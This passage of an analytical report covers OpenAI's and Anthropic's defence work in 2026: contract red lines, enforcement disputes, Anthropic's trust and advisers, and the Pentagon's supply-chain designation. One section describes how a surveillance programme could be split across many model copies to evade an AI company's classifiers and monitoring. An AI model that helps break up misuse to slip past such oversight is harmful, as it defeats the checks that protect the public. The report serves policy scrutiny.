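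Emma Belcher, who runs a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, asked about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use more often. Mulligan didn't know the studies, and replied that a war game OpenAI had just hosted at the forum hadn't ended that way. One game is weak evidence, particularly when it comes from a company whose models were already in the weapons laboratories.

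Mulligan also wants the government to see new models before their release. In 2025, she said, that depended on people like her and Chhabra deciding to pick up the phone. She told UCLA that she had joined OpenAI because she expected AI companies, not the government, to make the decade's most important national-security decisions. Critics worry about the same prospect because the companies are unelected.

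On China, she told the Cipher Brief conference that export controls matter but that the United States also has to innovate faster. She expected that in 2026 agencies would stop treating AI as a chat window and rebuild their three to five most important processes around it.

### Baker on human judgement

Baker made her fullest public remarks on military AI at a conference in April 2026. She said the government would have to educate a generation of analysts, service members and diplomats to keep applying what the Pentagon calls "appropriate human judgment", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*. AI could change everything from paperwork to the "targeting cycle", the steps by which a military finds a target, decides whether to strike it and checks the result. She added that mistakes have far worse consequences in some of these uses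 than in others, and that no large language model, including OpenAI's, is foolproof.

Training is a sensible answer to part of that problem, because an analyst who knows how models fail is more likely to catch a failure. But a trained analyst with two minutes to check forty recommendations may still approve them all. Missed failures can be dangerous. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* that, as CNN reported in September, the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of a false intelligence report written by AI.

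Baker also wanted cyber defenders to get early access to Spud, OpenAI's name for a model then in development, so that they could find and patch weaknesses before everyone else had it. Early access would put into practice the "defender's window" that Nakasone talks about. She worried that the United States would "try a bunch of wrong things" before finding the right policy, and hoped it would find that policy before a crisis forced it to. In September 2026 she was "cautiously optimistic" about American cooperation with China on AI and called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Mulligan talks about China mainly as a competitor, so the two women may differ in emphasis, though Baker, as a policy chief, has more reason to discuss diplomacy than Mulligan, who sells to the Pentagon.

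### The February 2026 agreement

OpenAI and the Pentagon drafted the outline of their agreement in about a day, while the Pentagon was still arguing with Anthropic over similar limits. Altman announced the deal on 27 February, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He later conceded that it had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

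The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says three red lines apply and has published some of the wording meant to enforce them.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published wording rules out |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since a March amendment, also intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
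| No directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that law or Pentagon policy reserves for a person |

The wording is narrower than the slogans because, for weapons and automated decisions, it forbids only what existing rules forbid. Understanding AI points out that American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons.

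OpenAI therefore bases much of its case on enforcement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. It believes an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the layers of technical and human checks between a model and its user, including programs called classifiers that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It also says the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing will still apply if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens them.

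OpenAI added the surveillance amendment on 2 March, after a public backlash. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the models. The revised deal was still unsigned on 3 March, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). That week, an OpenAI robotics manager announced that she was resigning over the agreement (AFP, *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026).

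### The dispute over enforcement

Outsiders cannot check any of this against the contract, because neither side has released it. Mulligan promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. Days later she told a critic on X that she wasn't obliged to share contract language, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, told The Intercept that only publication could settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, doubted that the contract contained the NSA exclusion. The complaint about the missing contract is fair, although neither Carson nor The Intercept is neutral. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

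Mulligan's most damaging reply came the day after the announcement, when someone asked her whether the Pentagon could use the models to analyse commercial data about Americans at scale. She answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". But two Pentagon agencies had already bought such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought phone location data without warrants, with its lawyers' approval, and the NSA had bought internet records. Nakasone, who was on OpenAI's board when Mulligan replied, had confirmed the NSA purchases in a 2023 letter to Wyden. Mulligan may have had some narrower practice in mind, but her claim was wrong as she worded it. Two days later, OpenAI's amendment explicitly covered purchased data.

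Her colleague Noam Brown, a researcher, wrote that Mulligan had also assured him that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explains why this helps only in part. The armed forces operate mainly under Title 10, as does some of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and an analyst could study the same purchased data under either title. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said the exclusion narrowed the problem but didn't solve it.

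*Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), raises a legal objection that goes beyond any one clause: OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws that the Pentagon itself interprets. If the two disagree about whether some use counts as domestic surveillance, the Pentagon acts on its own reading and OpenAI complains afterwards. The word "intentionally" makes this worse. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of forty Americans, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them. Cancelling the contract wouldn't undo the search, and the government might resist losing a tool its commanders had come to rely on.

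OpenAI's best answer is its safety stack, since software can block a request before any lawyer gets involved. Mulligan made this argument on LinkedIn, stressing layered safeguards and the direct involvement of AI experts. Tillipman accepts that the stack may be the strongest protection on offer, but she questions what happens when it blocks something lawful. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the protection lasts only while OpenAI's models are better than those of less scrupulous rivals.

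There are also practical gaps. Understanding AI notes that an agency could divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model so that no copy saw enough to recognise it. An OpenAI engineer might work it out, but reporting a classified programme could end their career or lead to prosecution. The article presents autonomous weapons as less of a concern, because today's largest models need too much computing power to fit comfortably in a drone.

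Together, the safeguards could probably stop crude misuse, such as an officer asking a model to compile a file on a protester. They are much less likely to stop a programme that the Pentagon's own lawyers have approved, and the government defended the surveillance that Snowden exposed by saying its lawyers had approved it. Mulligan's job in 2013 was to answer the public's questions about those leaks. She could reasonably have concluded from this that officials mostly act in good faith, but the public was worried about what officials did while believing it was legal.

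### The July 2026 principles

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national-security and law-enforcement work with any government. David Kris, an outside national-security expert, helped run the process, and staff took part in listening sessions, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company committed to supporting uses that benefit people, working with partners who share its values, strengthening democratic institutions and keeping people accountable for grave decisions.

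The principles are more specific than the February red lines in several places. On surveillance, OpenAI won't support using AI to fabricate evidence, to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them. It also rules out automated decisions that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. OpenAI may narrow or end its relationship with a partner that persistently breaks the principles. Being an American ally is not enough to qualify as a partner.

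The principles are more permissive on weapons than February's slogan. OpenAI defines "appropriate human judgment", the phrase Baker had used in April, as informed human decisions about the conditions of use: what type of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints. The definition doesn't require a person to approve each action. As written, the principles could allow OpenAI to support drones that a commander has authorised to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre box for six hours, even if no one approved the individual strikes. They also leave room for offensive operations and for help with targeting, which gets "heightened scrutiny" when a system automates much of the process.

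OpenAI says the red lines in its Pentagon agreement still stand and are consistent with the principles. That claim is hard to reconcile with an unqualified promise not to direct autonomous weapons, though it fits the narrower contract wording well enough. The principles at least make OpenAI's real position public, which the February announcement did not.

How strict they are in practice will depend on individual cases. OpenAI plans to apply them to each opportunity through a set process and build up precedents, which it compares to "case law". Unlike courts, which publish their rulings, OpenAI has promised to share its precedents only within the company, subject to legal and security limits. It also supports legislation on military AI, which would bind its competitors too.

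Sarah Yager joined OpenAI in June 2026 as its first lead for human rights and responsible deployment, with a focus on military uses. OpenAI approached her soon after the Pentagon deal, and she hesitated because she suspected it was a branding exercise. Since joining, she has had international experts ask the models high-stakes questions, including about the laws of war, and engineers have adjusted the models in response. Forlini reports that Yager worries about how the military will use AI in targeting. When UCLA asked Mulligan what kept her up at night, she named the sceptics who still see no need to change how they work.

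## How much power do Richard Fontaine and Anthropic's security advisers have?

As a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Richard Fontaine helps choose most of the directors who oversee Anthropic's managers, but he can't give those managers orders. The trust had four trustees in late October 2026, so he presumably needed at least two others to agree with him. He also sits on Anthropic's advisory council, but that seat gives him no vote.

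### A trust that picks directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders usually elect the directors of such a company, and they may not want directors who would cost them money. Anthropic therefore gave a trust the power to choose most of its directors.

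The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. They cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this rule is meant to make them independent enough to balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. If a director wanted to hold back a dangerous but profitable model, for example, a trustee with a million dollars in Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to replace that director.

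The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic value but elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each of the seven board seats in early October 2026. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held three. The other four were the Trust's to fill. It had given three to Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

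That vacancy mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. With three directors on each side, he would have won a tied vote, so for more than four months the Trust was not using its right to a majority.

Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board after Fontaine joined the Trust. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House after a career in corporate finance. Neither comes from defence or intelligence, so if Fontaine has been pressing for directors with a background like his own, he has not succeeded.

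### What the trustees cannot do

Anthropic described the Trust's limits in the share-offering document it filed on 26 October 2026, shortly before it went public. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can elect and remove directors and give advice. If Fontaine wanted Anthropic to accept a particular Pentagon contract, he would have to persuade the executives, or persuade his fellow trustees to replace directors until the board made the executives accept it. Trustees would be unlikely to replace directors over one contract.

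The seven founders also jointly control a special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't pick (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

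Outsiders have long argued about whether anyone could overrule the Trust. In 2023 a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described as a failsafe. A later post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that the unpublished trust agreement would plainly show that the Trust had no real power. loops found no override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that any override must be in that agreement.

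Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them, but that the Trust will run the company once enough founders leave. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's purpose well against outside investors but poorly against the founders.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on defence as a member of the JASON group of scientists, joined in October. None of the four made a career in AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, who was among the first trustees in 2023.

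The fifth seat became empty in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees can't own shares in Anthropic, but they can evidently take a job there afterwards, and a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to please the company's executives. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee.

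### Fontaine's career and views

Fontaine is a foreign-policy expert who has never run a government agency. He advised the Republican senator John McCain, worked at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. He is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. He also directs the North American group of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum where officials, executives and academics from North America, Europe and Asia discuss world problems.

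When he joined the Trust in June 2025, Fontaine said that "transformative AI" was on the near-term horizon and that companies had to consider its effects on security, jobs and human interactions. According to Anthropic, he added that his conversations with its leaders had convinced him they took these challenges seriously.

Fontaine has written much more about China. In *Lost Decade* (2024), he and the former diplomat Robert Blackwill argued that the United States had announced a pivot to Asia and then failed to carry it out while China grew stronger. Tom's Hardware quotes CNAS as saying that the government's access to computing power will have a "decisive role" in whether the United States leads the world in AI.

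These views are consistent with Dario Amodei's belief that democracies must stay ahead in AI, but they don't show what Fontaine would do if staying ahead of China meant releasing a model before Anthropic had finished testing it. That is the hardest choice a trustee with his background might face, because his work on China would incline him to favor a quick release even though the Trust's purpose might require a delay.

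### The eleven advisers

The table gives the positions that the council's members held when Anthropic announced it on 27 August 2025, as listed by Intelligence Community News.

| Member | Main former post | Party or administration | Other positions in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri | Republican | Boards of Tenet Healthcare and Nightwing, a cyber company; HB Strategies |
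| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Obama and Biden | Lecturer, Yale Law School |
| Richard Fontaine | Adviser to Senator McCain | Worked for a Republican | Long-Term Benefit Trust; CNAS; Trilateral Commission |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Obama and Biden | None listed |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | First Trump | Chief executive, Wolverine Global |
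| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson | Republican; first Trump | VEON, a telecoms company; US-China commission |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Biden | None listed |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer | Worked for a Democrat | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; US-China commission |
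| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, NSA | Career civil servant | None listed |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting defence secretary | First Trump | Chief executive, Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chaired the defence appropriations subcommittee | Democrat | University of Chicago; MSNBC analyst |

Five members came from the Republican side, five from the Democratic side, and Luber was a civil servant for 38 years.

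Shanahan had the most direct interest in military spending, through Leidos, a large defence contractor, and CAE, which sells military training. Hodges and Kuiken both sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects American security. Its remit includes export controls on chips, and Anthropic campaigns for strict ones. Both men could therefore advise Congress on a policy while advising a company that wanted it. This overlap is a reason for disclosure, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced either of them, since they may well have favoured such controls already.

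Anthropic (2025) gave the council's remit as applications, partnerships and standards but disclosed little else about it. The company promised to name more members "in the coming months" but seems not to have done so. It didn't say what the advisers earn or how often they meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the council works on Anthropic's plans every month or mostly lets the company use its members' names.

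### What Anthropic was selling

Anthropic already had a product for these agencies when it formed the council. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of Claude that refuse less often when they handle classified material and are better at intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to national security. A chatbot that refuses to work with documents marked "secret" is useless to an analyst whose documents are nearly all marked that way. Anthropic could remove that obstacle while still forbidding some uses by contract, so the change in refusals is not a general loosening.

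The Pentagon office that signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By February 2026, the Pentagon and other agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also said Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks.

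Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, probably has more influence over the company's national-security work than anyone on its advisory council. As an employee, he deals with agencies and executives constantly, while council members give advice when asked. Before joining Anthropic, he worked on technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council staff.

### One man on two bodies

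Fontaine's two roles could conflict. He helps Anthropic's executives find national-security work as an adviser, and as a trustee he helps choose the directors who must judge whether those executives have taken on the right work. If the council recommended an intelligence project that went badly, he would be assessing the results of advice he may have given. If Anthropic pays its advisers, he would also have a financial tie to the company, though not the ownership stake that the Trust's rules exclude. Both concerns are inferences from the structure, and nobody has shown that he has mishandled either role.

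Anthropic made a sound argument for putting a security expert on the Trust. The company said transformative AI would reshape international security, and Shah expected Fontaine's experience to help guide Anthropic through the consequences. The trustees choose directors for a company that works with intelligence agencies and the military, so at least one trustee should understand those institutions. But that is no reason for the same person to also advise the executives, when Anthropic could have asked any of several hundred other former officials.

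Jacob Davis argues more broadly in Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) that Anthropic's choice of trustees indicates what it takes humanity's interests to be. He sees Fontaine's appointment as a sign of an ongoing merger between Anthropic, the American security establishment and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He points to the bad reputation of CNAS and the Trilateral Commission among critics of American security policy, and to the commission's 1975 report *The Crisis of Democracy*, which Noam Chomsky attacked.

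The 1975 report is poor evidence about Fontaine, who had no part in it. Davis also overstates Anthropic's role in choosing Fontaine, because existing trustees elect new ones and only consult the company. His underlying point still holds. The Trust acts for people all over the world, and two of its four members advise or have advised the American government on defence. Trustees with that background may be slow to notice when American interests and humanity's differ. The evidence that Anthropic and the security establishment have merged is weaker, since the company had been fighting the Pentagon for most of a year by the time Davis wrote.

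### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved.

Amodei gave different kinds of reason for the limits on surveillance and weapons. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because AI can assemble the data that agencies already buy without warrants into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The limit on weapons might therefore be temporary.

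Anthropic and the Pentagon were already negotiating when American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir, a defence contractor. Scientific American reported that the episode made the talks worse. Later that month, Hegseth issued an order against company restrictions that required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

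Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the appeals court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on 26 February, and Trump's order to federal agencies and OpenAI's rival deal followed the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

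Besides ending a contract, a supply-chain risk designation can force other Pentagon contractors to remove a product from their sensitive work. If Shanahan was still on Leidos's board in March, he was advising Anthropic while helping to oversee a company that might have to remove Claude.

Anthropic went to court twice because the Pentagon had made two parallel designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and denied it a fair process before acting, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

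The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, and said its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

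The majority's worry is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, because the label also affects contractors who are content with Anthropic's terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

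A court victory may come too late for Anthropic to win back much of the Pentagon's classified work. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on. Even if Anthropic won the work back, that rule would limit what it could do about uses it forbids.

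Anthropic wants to work with the Pentagon again. In late August it advertised for a head of national security sales, at up to $700,000 a year. *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* lists responsibility for revenue targets and for relationships with senior military and intelligence leaders. In *Anthropic (Re-)Enlists for War*, Groz (2026) took the advertisement as a sign that the dispute might soon end. It isn't a sign that Anthropic had given in, since Amodei had said in February that he wanted to keep serving the Pentagon with both limits in place.

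Several former officials publicly sided with Anthropic, including Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA. Hayden isn't one of the eleven advisers, and nothing public indicates that the council recruited him or issued a position of its own. Amodei's February statement doesn't mention the council. Individual members may have helped in private or spoken for themselves, but the council doesn't deserve credit for support that others organised. Its connections also didn't prevent the designation, although one member had been Trump's acting defence secretary.
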